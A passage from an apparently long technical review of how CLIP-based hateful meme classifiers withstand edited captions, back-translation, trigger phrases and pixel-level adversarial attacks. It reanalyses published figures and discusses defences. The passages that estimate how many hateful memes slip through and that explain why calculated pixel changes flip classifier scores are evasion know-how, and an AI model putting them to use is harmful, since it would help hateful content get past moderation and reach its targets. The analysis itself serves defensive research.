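The test set was probably smaller than the stated 1,003 memes, though. The paper gives 39 accuracies for the combined tests, including the clean baselines and a version of MemeBLIP2 with an extra module. With 1,003 memes, almost any three-decimal accuracy would be possible, and only about half would match a whole number of correct answers out of 507, but 37 of the 39 do. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) gives 507 as the size of PrideMM's usual test set, and Liu and colleagues used the usual split for MemeBLIP2. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025)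 has 472 test memes after leaving out damaged files, also about a tenth of the data. If the test set had 507 memes, the margin of error would be 3.8 points, more than any of MemeCLIP's losses from a transcript edit.

This margin is for estimating accuracy on new memes. It's too strict for a before-and-after comparison, because the same classifier judged the same memes both times. What matters there is how many answers changed in each direction. With 507 memes, the targeted edits cost MemeCLIP about 18 correct answers overall. Two different results would produce that figure:

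| | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Flip rate | Chance of a gap this large if the edits had no overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers changed | 20 | 2 | 5% | well under 1% |
| Many answers changed | 70 | 52 | 19% | about 10% |

In the first case, the loss is small and almost certainly real. In the second, the overall loss might be due to chance, but the classifier is far less stable. Telling the two cases apart would require the answers for each meme, and the paper gives only totals. It also gives one figure per test and doesn't report the variation between training runs. Clean scores vary by a similar amount between teams: MemeCLIP's accuracy on PrideMM is 76.1% in Shah and colleagues' tests, 75.1% in Sharma and Patil's, and 74.3% in Rainbow Noise.

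### How many hateful memes got through?

The paper gives no evasion rates, but they can be estimated from its F1 scores. These are probably F1 scores for the hateful class alone. Tong and colleagues describe them as macro-averaged, but macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy when both classes are the same size, and MemeBLIP2 has an F1 of 76.6 and an accuracy of 72.4% with typos. The results for GPT-4.1 also support the hateful-class reading. If a model answers only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of its success rates on hateful and harmless memes. Calculating GPT-4.1's AUROCs from its F1 scores on this assumption gives values within 0.1 points of all five reported for the transcript tests.

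The F1 for the hateful class is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of hateful memes caught and e is the number of errors of both kinds. For unedited transcripts, MemeCLIP made 257 errors per 1,000 memes and had an F1 of 0.726, so

c = 0.726 × 257 / (2 × 0.274) ≈ 340

In PrideMM, 49% of memes are hateful, or about 490 in every 1,000. MemeCLIP caught 69% of these and missed the other 150. It also wrongly flagged 107 of the 510 harmless memes, or 21%. The table gives the same estimates for every test, with the share of hateful memes flagged first and the share of harmless memes flagged second.

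| Transcript | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69% / 21% | 85% / 31% | 62% / 15% |
| Typos | 68% / 24% | 92% / 47% | 62% / 18% |
| Targeted character edits | 65% / 23% | 84% / 38% | 67% / 18% |
| Trigger phrases | 68% / 23% | 85% / 36% | 62% / 15% |
| Back-translation | 69% / 21% | 75% / 31% | 62% / 16% |

MemeBLIP2's accuracy was almost the same with typos (72.4%) as with back-translation (71.9%), but typos made it flag more memes, both hateful and non-hateful. Misspelling a hateful transcript would therefore have made detection more likely on average. Back-translation made it catch fewer hateful memes, though how many fewer is uncertain because its accuracy on unedited memes is 76.8% in the transcript tests but 75.7% in the picture and combined tests. If the lower figure is used as the baseline, it caught only 76% of hateful memes before any edits, and back-translation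 barely changed that.

Targeted edits that made many words unreadable reduced the number of hateful memes MemeCLIP caught from about 340 to 317 per 1,000 test memes. At least about 7% of the hateful memes it had detected therefore got through, and the share is higher if the edits also led it to catch some that it had previously missed. For typos and trigger phrases, the minimum is about 2%. These are estimates from rounded figures.

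### Did the edits move the threshold or scramble the ranking?

MemeCLIP's AUROC fell only from 83.4 to 81.9 with the targeted edits, to 83.0 with typos, and to 83.3 with both trigger phrases and back-translation. Since AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks memes, these small drops could mean that the edits shifted all the scores together and left the threshold in the wrong place.

That explanation fits MemeBLIP2 well. Typos lowered its AUROC by only 0.4 points but made it flag many more memes, both hateful and harmless, as happens when all scores rise. The explanation fits MemeCLIP less well, because the targeted edits made it miss more hateful memes and flag more harmless ones, whereas a shift in one direction would reduce one of these errors. The edits seem instead to have reordered memes whose scores were near the threshold, which can lower accuracy by several points without changing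 the overall ranking much.

AUROC probably also understates the problem for a real platform, because Tong and colleagues edited harmless memes as well as hateful ones. Suppose a platform flags memes that score above 0.5, two hateful memes score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.3, and an edit lowers a score by 0.25. Editing all four leaves AUROC at 1, even though the second hateful meme falls to 0.45 and is no longer flagged. Editing only the hateful memes lowers AUROC to 0.75.

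| Memes edited | Hateful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.3 | 100 | 75% |
| All four | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.05 | 100 | 75% |
| Only the hateful ones | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.6, 0.3 | 75 | 50% |

When every meme is edited, both hateful memes still score above the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would catch them without false alarms. When only the hateful memes are edited, one scores below a harmless meme, so no threshold separates the hateful memes from the harmless ones. The third row is closer to what a platform would face.

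### Robustness scores that are always close to 1

The paper also gives each result an "absolute robustness" score, which is meant to be 1 if an edit changes nothing:

absolute robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − edited accuracy) / 100

Dividing by 100 makes sense if accuracy is a percentage, in which case a fall from 74.3 to 70.8 would give 0.965. But Tong and colleagues entered accuracies as fractions between 0 and 1, so the same fall gives 0.99965. On this scale, even a classifier that got every edited meme wrong would score about 0.993.

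Some of the printed scores also look like copying errors. MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2 have the same three scores (0.99995, 0.99970 and 0.99980) in the tests with damaged pictures, although their losses differ. MemeCLIP's accuracy rose with the faint pattern, so its score there should be above 1.

The second measure, relative robustness, is more useful. It divides the edited accuracy by the clean accuracy, which gives 0.953 for MemeCLIP with targeted edits. Subtracting this from 1 gives 4.7%, the lowest flip rate that could have produced the loss in accuracy. A classifier that had lost all ability to tell the classes apart would score about 0.67, because it would still get half of the memes right by guessing. Tong and colleagues instead give 0 as the score for such a classifier.

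### Edited transcripts with damaged pictures

The combined tests change the transcript and damage the picture at the same time. The table gives accuracies, and its "unchanged" column repeats the results for transcript edits alone.

| Classifier and transcript | Picture unchanged | Faint pattern | Standard distortions | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP, unedited | 74.4% | 75.3% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
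| MemeCLIP, typos | 72.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| MemeCLIP, targeted edits | 70.8% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| MemeCLIP, trigger phrases | 72.5% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| MemeCLIP, back-translation | 74.3% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 68.9% |
| MemeBLIP2, unedited | 75.7% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| MemeBLIP2, typos | 72.4% | 68.0% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MemeBLIP2, targeted edits | 72.4% | 72.8% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
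| MemeBLIP2, trigger phrases | 74.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| MemeBLIP2, back-translation | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

MemeCLIP's worst result, 66.4%, comes from combining back-translation with the standard distortions. Back-translation alone did not lower its score and the distortions alone lowered it by two points, but together they lowered it by eight. Typos with the same distortions lowered it by only three points, which counts against one possible explanation, that MemeCLIP normally reads the original words in the picture and the distortions prevent this. If that were the cause, typos should show the same pattern, since the model would also need the picture to compensate for them.

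MemeBLIP2 shows the reverse. Back-translation alone lowered its accuracy the most, to 71.9%, but its accuracy was higher when the image was damaged too. Swapping the two classifiers' accuracies for back-translation alone would make both sets of results look more consistent, so the rows may have been mixed up. The AUROCs fit that explanation less well for MemeBLIP2, and the paper doesn't mention the inconsistency. Until somebody reruns these tests, the 66.4% is weak evidence that paraphrasing is especially dangerous.

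Tong and colleagues conclude that MemeCLIP loses less performance than MemeBLIP2, with average accuracy losses of 2.9 and 3.7 points respectively over the twelve combinations. However, the twelve losses listed for MemeCLIP average 3.1 points, which leaves a gap of about 0.6 points, or roughly three memes in a test set of 507. The AUROCs are better evidence for the conclusion, since they fell by an average of 2.2 points for MemeCLIP and 4.1 for MemeBLIP2.

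They attribute this difference partly to CLIP's trainable image encoder, but MemeCLIP keeps that encoder frozen, as they explain in their own introduction. They also argue mathematically that CLIP's embeddings hardly change when an image changes slightly, because its training has converged. This doesn't follow, since convergence means that small changes to the encoder's weights no longer reduce the training loss. The encoder can still respond strongly to a small change in its input, and it often does, as is well known from adversarial images that fool CLIP.

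### Other tests of CLIP-based classifiers

There seem to be no published results for Hate-CLIPper, ISSUES or RGCL on edited captions, or for any CLIP-based meme classifier on redrawn captions, so the direct evidence comes almost entirely from one benchmark and one classifier. Newer benchmarks don't fill this gap. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,000 memes built around 25 features that make hate hard to detect, five of which involve disguised or evasive text, but it tests vision-language models that generate text rather than classifiers built on CLIP embeddings.

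The abstract of *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* concerns CLIP and the Hateful Memes data. It describes two attacks, FGSM and PGD, which use the model's gradients to find the most damaging small change to its input.

| Input attacked | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Image | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Text | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Both | 62.6 | 61.1 |

According to the abstract, attacks on images did more damage than attacks on text, but the losses it reports are nearly equal and slightly larger for text.

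These losses of 11 to 13 points are much larger than MemeCLIP's, but they don't come from caption edits. FGSM and PGD adjust continuous values, such as pixel brightness. For text, they presumably altered the lists of numbers that represent the word pieces, and the result may not match any text a person could type. The experiment suggests that CLIP's text input can be about as fragile as its image input when an attacker can change the model's internal numbers directly, which someone who posts memes can't do.

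Classifiers lose much more performance when tested on unfamiliar memes with unedited captions than they do in Rainbow Noise's tests. Sharma and Patil trained MemeCLIP to detect hate on PrideMM and tested it on the Hateful Memes Challenge, where it had an accuracy of 57.8% and an AUROC of 59.9, against 75.1% and 82.9 on PrideMM's own test set. ISSUES did about as badly on the challenge, with 58.0% and 60.2. Mei and colleagues trained Hate-CLIPper on HarMeme's memes about COVID-19 and tested it on the challenge, where it did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5% and an AUROC of 52.4. RGCL's training raised the AUROC to 59.4 but the accuracy only to 50.9%. Part of this failure comes from HarMeme's labels, which mark memes as harmful rather than hateful.

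Sharma and Patil also collected, from six datasets, memes whose label depends on a small detail in the words, the picture or both. On the hate portion, MemeCLIP's accuracy was 66.6% and Hate-CLIPper's was 71.1%. Damaging a single word might lower accuracy most on such memes, but Sharma and Patil tested them with their captions intact. The collection also differs from PrideMM in topic and source, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the small details alone.

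In Rainbow Noise, MemeCLIP lost two to four points from a starting accuracy of 74%, judging the same kind of meme it had trained on. Given these results, a classifier facing unfamiliar memes may start much closer to chance, with many more of its scores near the threshold, so an edit of the same size could change more of its answers.

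## Do meme classifiers rely more on the caption or on the picture?

Editing a caption can change a classifier's answer more if the classifier relies more on the caption, though other factors also matter. Most studies of classifiers built without CLIP find that the words are more useful than the picture, although two of them find that the classifiers respond more strongly to the picture. CLIP-based classifiers seem to get more from the image than from the transcript, but the image includes the caption as pixels, so they may still depend mainly on the words.

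### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal and colleagues attribute 83% of a classifier's predictions to the text. They calculated this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that they used to divide the classifier's score among the parts of the input.

The simplest version has two players, the transcript and the image. Suppose a classifier gives the skunk meme these scores for meanness:

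| Input the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Transcript only | 0.5 |
| Image only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The transcript adds 0.3 if it is added first (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.6 if it is added second (0.9 − 0.3). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. The image adds 0.1 if it is first and 0.4 if it is second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the transcript's share is 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%.

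If neither the caption nor the picture raised the score alone but the two together did, each would get half the credit. A 50% share can therefore come from a classifier that adds up two equally useful inputs or from one that responds only to their combination.

Aggarwal and colleagues treated each word and each image patch as a separate player. They used roughly as many patches as words, so a six-word caption goes with nine patches. Those 15 players can form 32,768 groups, too many to score for every meme, so they estimated the values from random groups. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced the method in *MM-SHAP* (2022) and designed it not to depend on accuracy, so it gives text and image shares even for a model that fails its task completely.

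A high text share therefore doesn't mean that the classifier uses the text well, and a more even share isn't necessarily better. When Aggarwal and colleagues added image descriptions to the transcripts in training, the text share fell to 52%, but macro-F1 on the challenge's memes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.49.

The 83% applies to the classifier that joins RoBERTa's text features to ResNet's image features, the only one tested this way. The printed formula also adds positive and negative values together, so a word that raises the score can cancel out one that lowers it, even though both matter. If the code does the same, the 83% is less reliable.

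### Text-only classifiers on unfamiliar memes

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether classifiers need the picture when the memes come from a new source. They trained three meme classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others. For comparison, they gave only the transcripts to three text classifiers: Google's Perspective, a BERT model, and an SVM, which is a simpler model. They trained the BERT model and the SVM on 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets, none of which contained memes. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

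| Classifier | HarMeme | MAMI | Challenge memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT (text and image) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| UNITER (text and image) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa and ResNet (text and image) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Perspective (text only) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| BERT (text only) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SVM (text only) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The text classifiers did about as well as the meme classifiers, and Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from this that only the text helps a classifier generalise. However, random guessing would score about 0.47 on HarMeme and 0.50 on the other two datasets, and most of these classifiers scored close to that. Since the classifiers hardly generalised, it's hard to tell from these results whether the text or the picture helps more.

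The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the picture, because the text classifiers both lacked the picture and had more varied training data. A BERT model trained on the transcripts of the same memes would have isolated it.

Adding an image description to the transcript raised BERT's average only from 0.51 to 0.52 and Perspective's from 0.49 to 0.52. This may mean that the picture adds little, or that a literal description leaves out what makes the picture and caption hateful together.

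### Changing only the words or only the picture

Confounders test reliance more directly. Aggarwal and colleagues picked 100 hateful memes that showed well-known people and made two kinds of harmless versions. For image confounders, they kept the words and replaced the person, for example Adolf Hitler with Anne Frank. For text confounders, they kept the picture and changed the words with a sentence-rewriting program. The table gives the macro-F1 of the RoBERTa and ResNet classifier on each set.

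| Training data | Image confounders | Text confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| MAMI | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| HarMeme | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A classifier that relies mainly on the words would produce this pattern. On a set with equal numbers of hateful memes and their image confounders, a classifier that ignored the picture would give both memes in each pair the same label and get half right. Its macro-F1 would be 0.50 if it flagged half of the pairs and 0.33 if it gave every meme the same label, and the 0.43 lies within this range. The same classifier could change its label when the words change instead.

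The size of the gap is less certain, because macro-F1 depends on the mix of labels, and part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.75 could come from different mixes in the two sets. The sets probably aren't balanced between hateful and harmless memes, since a score of 0.17 on a balanced set would mean getting about four memes in five wrong, which is much worse than guessing.

The 0.75 is also higher than the same classifier's 0.62 on ordinary challenge memes, so the text confounders must have been unusually easy. The rewriting program may have changed the words in obvious ways. Some of the 100 memes may also have come from the classifier's training data. If so, it could have memorised their captions as hateful, which would help it recognise the originals and make it flag the same words over a new picture.

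### Taking away one of MemeCLIP's inputs

Tong and colleagues ran a similar test on MemeCLIP, this time leaving the image embedding out of the fusion step in one run and the transcript embedding out in the other.

| What MemeCLIP used | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and image | 74.3% | 83.4 |
| Transcript only | 58.9% | 64.8 |
| Transcript only, with typos | 50.1% | 53.3 |
| Image only | 48.5% | 48.3 |

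Neither the transcript nor the image was sufficient on its own. MemeCLIP did better with the transcript, and so did MemeBLIP2, which scored 56.0% with the transcript and 46.0% with the image. Tong and colleagues conclude that both classifiers rely mostly on the caption.

MemeCLIP was never trained with an input missing, though, and its classification layers learned to process products of the two embeddings. If the layers in the earlier smell example received only the transcript's number instead of the product, they would flag "love the way you smell today" over any picture and never flag "you smell nothing like this". They would get two of the four memes right instead of all four, even though the original classifier used both inputs equally.

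CLIP's image embedding contains a lot of useful information, even though MemeCLIP did no better than chance when Tong and colleagues gave it nothing else. In tests by Shah and colleagues, a classifier trained on that embedding alone reached an AUROC of 80.5 on PrideMM.

The results with typos are also evidence against the conclusion that the transcript supplies most of the signal. Typos reduced transcript-only accuracy to chance, but they lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy by only 2.2 points when it also had the image. If most of the signal came from the transcript, the full classifier should have lost much more. The image, which still contained the original words, must have supplied much of the signal.

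### Training a separate classifier for each input

A fairer comparison trains one classifier on transcripts alone and another on images alone, so that neither is tested on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Ma, Ren and colleagues did this in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022) with ViLT, a transformer that processes words and image patches together. They used the challenge's unseen test set, as Burbi and colleagues did for CLIP. The table gives AUROCs, and its first row contains older results that Ma and colleagues quote from the competition.

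| Model | Transcript only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baselines | 62.7 | 54.6 | 73.4 (the best one) |
| ViLT | 58.3 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| CLIP embeddings | 63.4 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that text and image are equally important in the challenge's memes. This is true for ViLT, but CLIP's image embedding was far more useful than its text embedding on the same memes. Sharma and Patil also got better results from CLIP's image embedding than its text embedding on PrideMM and HarMeme.

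The transcript-only scores vary by only about five points, while the image-only scores range from 54.6 to 81.4. But CLIP's 81.4 could come largely from the caption, because its image encoder received the whole meme, including the text.

The training data matter as well. Ma and colleagues ran the same test on identifying a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. Macro-F1 was 52.5 with the text alone, 35.0 with the poster alone and 55.3 with both. A plot summary is nearly enough to identify the genre, whereas the challenge's organisers chose memes that would need both inputs.

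Ma and colleagues also removed inputs from the ViLT model they had trained on both transcripts and images. Its AUROC was 55.7 with transcripts only and 54.9 with images only, slightly below the scores of the versions trained on each input alone. Removing an input therefore distorted the results much less for ViLT than for MemeCLIP, perhaps because ViLT doesn't multiply the two inputs together.

Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022), in *Feels Bad Man*, argue that the picture is more informative than the caption. They trained VisualBERT models on hateful memes from the message board 4chan and harmless ones from the challenge. The AUROC was 0.85 when the hateful memes had captions and 0.81 when they had none. But the harmless memes always had captions, so in the second case a classifier could separate the two training classes just by checking for text. In both cases it could also learn to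 distinguish 4chan's images from the challenge's stock photographs. If the test memes were divided by source in the same way, a high score is weak evidence that the classifier detects hate.

### Why gradients point to the picture

Two studies of older classifiers found that the picture influenced the score more than the caption did. Both measured influence with gradients, which show how much the score would change if one number in the input changed slightly.

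*On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) summed the gradients for the image and the text over 500 challenge memes. The totals averaged 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text in VisualBERT, and 4.1 and 3.2 in ViLBERT, a similar model.

These totals depend on how many image regions or words each input has. Hee and colleagues note that the models always received 100 image regions, while captions averaged 14 words. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by these numbers gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, so each word had about 2.6 times as much influence as each region. Aggarwal and colleagues used similar numbers of words and patches, which removes most of this effect and probably explains part of the disagreement.

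Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues, in *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes*, used both gradients and removal on the same models. They labelled 5,000 memes from Twitter and tested three classifiers that had been trained on the challenge's data. The gradient totals were about twice as high for the image as for the text in two VisualBERT models, and about nine times as high in MMBT. But when they blanked out one input, the text proved more useful:

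| Classifier | Both inputs | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBT | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0 |
| VisualBERT | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| VisualBERT, pretrained on described photographs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

These are F1 scores for the hateful class. Guo and colleagues suspect that the classifiers give the picture too much weight. The scores are too low to show whether this is true, since MMBT and the first VisualBERT model were 70% accurate, while labelling every meme harmless would have been 73% accurate. The test is also inconclusive because blank images and empty transcripts are unfamiliar inputs to the classifiers.

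The two measurements don't really conflict. Blanking an input estimates how much useful information the classifier gets from it, while a gradient estimates how strongly the score reacts to a small change in the input, whether or not that change is related to hate.

### Reliance and vulnerability

Attacks on the picture can fool a classifier that relies mostly on the words. Reliance is how much an input affects the answers for ordinary memes, whereas vulnerability is how far somebody can push the score by changing that input, possibly into something that no ordinary meme contains.

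Suppose an additive classifier flags a meme when its total score is above zero.

| Input | Contribution in ordinary memes | Largest shift an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | −2 to 2 | 0.5 |
| Image | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3 |

The transcript determines how the classifier labels most ordinary memes. If a hateful meme gets 1.5 from its transcript and 0.2 from its image, the total is 1.7. The worst edit to the transcript lowers the total to 1.2, and the classifier still flags the meme. But the worst change to the image lowers the image's contribution from 0.2 to −2.8, far outside its usual range. The total falls to −1.3, and the classifier no longer flags the meme.

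An image leaves much more room for such changes than a sentence does. CLIP's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by the full range from dark to bright would move the score by 0.001. A single brightness step is 1/255 of that range, so changing one number by one step does practically nothing. If every number moves one step in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up:

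150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59

A person probably wouldn't notice the difference. A six-word caption has only 28 characters, and most changes to them are visible or damage the message.

However, the attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each number. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of changes. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so random changes of the same size would move the score by only about 0.0015. Random typos don't cancel out like this, because a caption has few words and a typo may well hit an important one.

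This fits the experiments by Evtimov and colleagues. Attackers with the training data flipped more answers by altering the picture, while people without skill or access flipped more by altering the transcript. Someone who respells a caption by hand is closer to the second group, so a classifier's reliance on the words probably matters more to them than its weakness to calculated pixel changes.

### Encoder failures and fusion failures

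Even if a classifier relies heavily on the words, it can miss a meme for several reasons. The text encoder may lose the meaning of a misspelled word, or the network that combines the text and image embeddings may misclassify the meme even when the text embedding keeps that meaning. OCR can also introduce errors into the transcript before it reaches the encoder, as Kirk and colleagues found on real memes.

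Some failures come from the text encoder. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed single characters in news texts, CLIP's text encoder assigned many of the texts to the wrong topic, with no picture or fusion step involved. Other failures come from the fusion step. A linear classifier on concatenated embeddings can't classify all four smell memes correctly, however good the encoders are.

The confounder errors that Mei and colleagues found in Hate-CLIPper also seem to come from the combination step. Their training method corrected some of these errors while leaving CLIP frozen, so CLIP's embeddings must already have contained at least some of the information needed to tell the memes apart.

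When text is missing, whether early or late fusion works better depends on the dataset. Ma and colleagues tested ViLT with the two inputs interacting from the first layer (early fusion) or only in the last (late fusion). On the challenge's memes, early fusion had the higher AUROC, 70.2 against 64.5. Its lead shrank to 60.2 against 57.8 when only 30% of the test memes kept their transcripts. On photographs of food with accompanying text, late fusion was slightly worse with complete inputs but better when text was missing. These tests removed text, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of misspelled transcripts.

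An experiment that swaps embeddings could show whether an edited caption evades a classifier by changing the image embedding, the transcript embedding, or both. Researchers would take hateful memes that the classifier detects, redraw the captions, and ask readers to confirm that the meaning is the same. They would then calculate the image and transcript embeddings before and after the edit and use the classifier to score all four combinations.

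| Image embedding | Transcript embedding | What a miss would show |
|---|---|---|
| original | edited | the change in the transcript is enough to cause the evasion |
| edited | original | the change in the image is enough |
| edited | edited | the edit works on the complete system |

If the classifier misses the meme only when both changes are made, their effects must have added up or reinforced each other. Repeating the test with the edited caption typed by hand instead of read by OCR would show how much of the effect came from OCR errors.

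This identifies which input caused the miss, but not whether the encoder or the fusion network failed. To find out, the researchers would keep CLIP frozen, train a new fusion network on a mix of original and edited memes, and test it on edited memes left out of training. If the new network caught most of the memes that the old one missed, without flagging many more harmless ones, the embeddings must still have contained the memes' meaning, and the old fusion network had failed to use it.

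If it didn't, the encoder would be the more likely cause, especially if concatenation, products and attention all missed the same memes. This second result would be weaker evidence, because a network can also fail when it has too few training examples.

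## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

An edited caption can't fool a classifier that ignores captions, but such a classifier would miss most hateful memes, because the caption usually carries part of the hateful message. Practical defences therefore still use the caption and try to limit the effect of edits. Researchers have tested two kinds on memes with altered captions: an extra layer that corrects the transcript embedding, and training on altered memes. Neither test used a CLIP-based classifier. Evidence for the other defences comes from plain text, images that aren't memes, or memes with unaltered captions.

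### Removing the words from the picture

The winning system in the 2020 Hateful Memes Challenge removed the caption from each picture but still gave its transformers the words as text. According to DrivenData, which ran the competition with Facebook AI, the system used OCR to find the words and an inpainting model to fill in the area behind them. An object detector and a Google service that links pictures to people, events and things on the web then processed the clean picture.

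The aim was to improve these tools' output, and any protection against edited captions was a side effect. Zhu (2020) reports in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* that the extra labels clearly helped two of the transformers, VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL, but did little or nothing for UNITER. Zhu doesn't give scores with and without the text removal, so its separate effect is unknown.

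Inpainting the caption out of the picture makes a redrawn edit work much like a transcript-only edit. If the inpainting is perfect, the new lettering can't change the image embedding, and only the transcript can lower the score. But the transcript is as vulnerable as before, and the system no longer has a second copy of the words in the image. Suppose OCR misreads the caption "love the way you smell today", set in unusual lettering, as "love the way you smile today". The system then erases the correct words from the picture and keeps only the wrong ones. A classifier that received the whole meme might still have picked up "smell" from the pixels.

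Zhu points out that a caption's position can also matter, because the same words can be hateful over a person and harmless over an object. For example, "the smelly one" is an insult if it labels a colleague in the picture and a description if it labels the skunk beside him. The picture with the caption removed and a plain transcript of the caption are the same in both cases.

The loss could be larger for a CLIP-based classifier, since Burbi and colleagues got far better results from CLIP's embedding of the whole meme than from its embedding of the transcript. Hate-CLIPper did no better when Kumar and Nandakumar removed the captions from its pictures, but they gave it correct transcripts. There seem to be no published tests of text removal on memes with edited captions. Such a test would be easy to set up, because all five winning teams in the Hateful Memes Challenge had to publish their code,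 according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020).

### The Text Denoising Adapter

Tong and colleagues built a defence into MemeBLIP2, the BLIP-2 counterpart of MemeCLIP that they tested in Rainbow Noise. Their Text Denoising Adapter is a small trained module that adjusts the transcript embedding before the classifier multiplies it with the image embedding. If x is the transcript embedding after its projection, the adapter computes its output y in three steps:

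g = sigmoid(W·x + b)

u = s · g · MLP(LayerNorm(x))

y = x + Dropout(u)

The gate g is calculated with learned weights W and b, and a sigmoid function keeps its value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 switches the correction off, and a value near 1 applies it in full. Tong and colleagues intend the gate to stay near 0 for clear captions and rise for noisy or sarcastic ones.

A small neural network, the MLP, computes the correction u. LayerNorm rescales x to a standard average and spread before the network processes it. The learned number s scales the correction, so that the adapter doesn't make large changes to embeddings that were already good.

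The last step is a residual connection, which adds the correction to the original embedding instead of replacing it. If the gate is closed, y equals x. Dropout randomly sets parts of the correction to zero during training and does nothing afterwards. A large correction could cancel part of x, so Tong and colleagues overstate the design when they say it guarantees that the original information is never lost.

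In the invented three-number example from earlier, a misspelling lowered the score from 0.42 to −0.12. To illustrate the intended effect, suppose s is 1 and the small network outputs (0.4, 0, −0.6) for the misspelled caption.

| Gate g | Corrected embedding | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.62) | −0.12 | no |
| 0.1 | (0.54, 0.6, 0.56) | −0.05 | no |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.6, 0.32) | 0.24 | yes |
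| 1 | (0.9, 0.6, 0.02) | 0.60 | yes |

The adapter has to learn both the gate and the correction from training examples, but Tong and colleagues trained it only on unedited memes, never on a damaged transcript paired with the original meme's label. Its only examples of how misspellings change an embedding were the OCR errors and odd spellings already in PrideMM. It also receives only x as input, so it can't distinguish a misspelling from a change of meaning if both produce the same embedding.

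Tong and colleagues tested the adapter on the twelve combinations of edited transcripts and damaged pictures. They conclude that it made MemeBLIP2 the most robust of the three models, because the model's accuracy fell by an average of 2.8% of its starting value, compared with 4.9% without the adapter. The full figures don't support this conclusion. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations.

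| | MemeBLIP2 | MemeBLIP2 with adapter | MemeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unedited memes | 75.7% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy, edited memes | 72.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 4.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% (3.9% in the paper) |
| AUROC, unedited memes | 82.1 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| AUROC, edited memes | 77.9 | 77.9 | 81.2 |

The adapter lost less accuracy mainly because it started lower. MemeBLIP2 with the adapter was less accurate than the original on both unedited and edited memes, scoring higher in only three of the twelve comparisons on edited ones. A small relative drop is not enough to show robustness, because a classifier that guessed at random would have a drop of zero.

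The 1.1-point difference on edited memes amounts to only about six memes if the test set had 507, so it doesn't prove that the adapter did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Estimates from the F1 scores, made in the same way as for the single edits, suggest that both versions caught about 72% of hateful memes across the twelve combinations, and that the version with the adapter wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless memes, compared with 28% for the original.

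Tong and colleagues also released PrideMM-Aug, a set of 10,000 altered memes for training, and plan to retrain both detectors on it. Training on altered memes teaches a classifier about edits more directly, and Aggarwal and colleagues had already tried a version of this.

### Training on altered memes

Aggarwal and colleagues tested two training methods in *HateProof* and then combined them. They reported the results for UNITER.

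Their contrastive training makes an altered copy of every training meme. The program blurs, speckles, recolours, mirrors or greys the picture, and it changes the capitals in the transcript, swaps in look-alike characters or adds typos. An extra term in the loss then raises the similarity between a meme and its altered copy and lowers its similarity to the other memes in the batch. RGCL's training has no such pairs. (Changing the capitals would make no difference to CLIP's text encoder.)

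Their other method is adversarial training with a framework called VILLA. It adds a little noise to the embeddings of either the words or the picture regions, but not both at once, instead of altering the memes, and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Using up to five noisy examples per meme helped, but using more lowered the score. The combined defence, called the ensemble, averages the probabilities from the two trained classifiers.

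The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each defence added on the altered test memes. A minus sign means UNITER did better without the defence.

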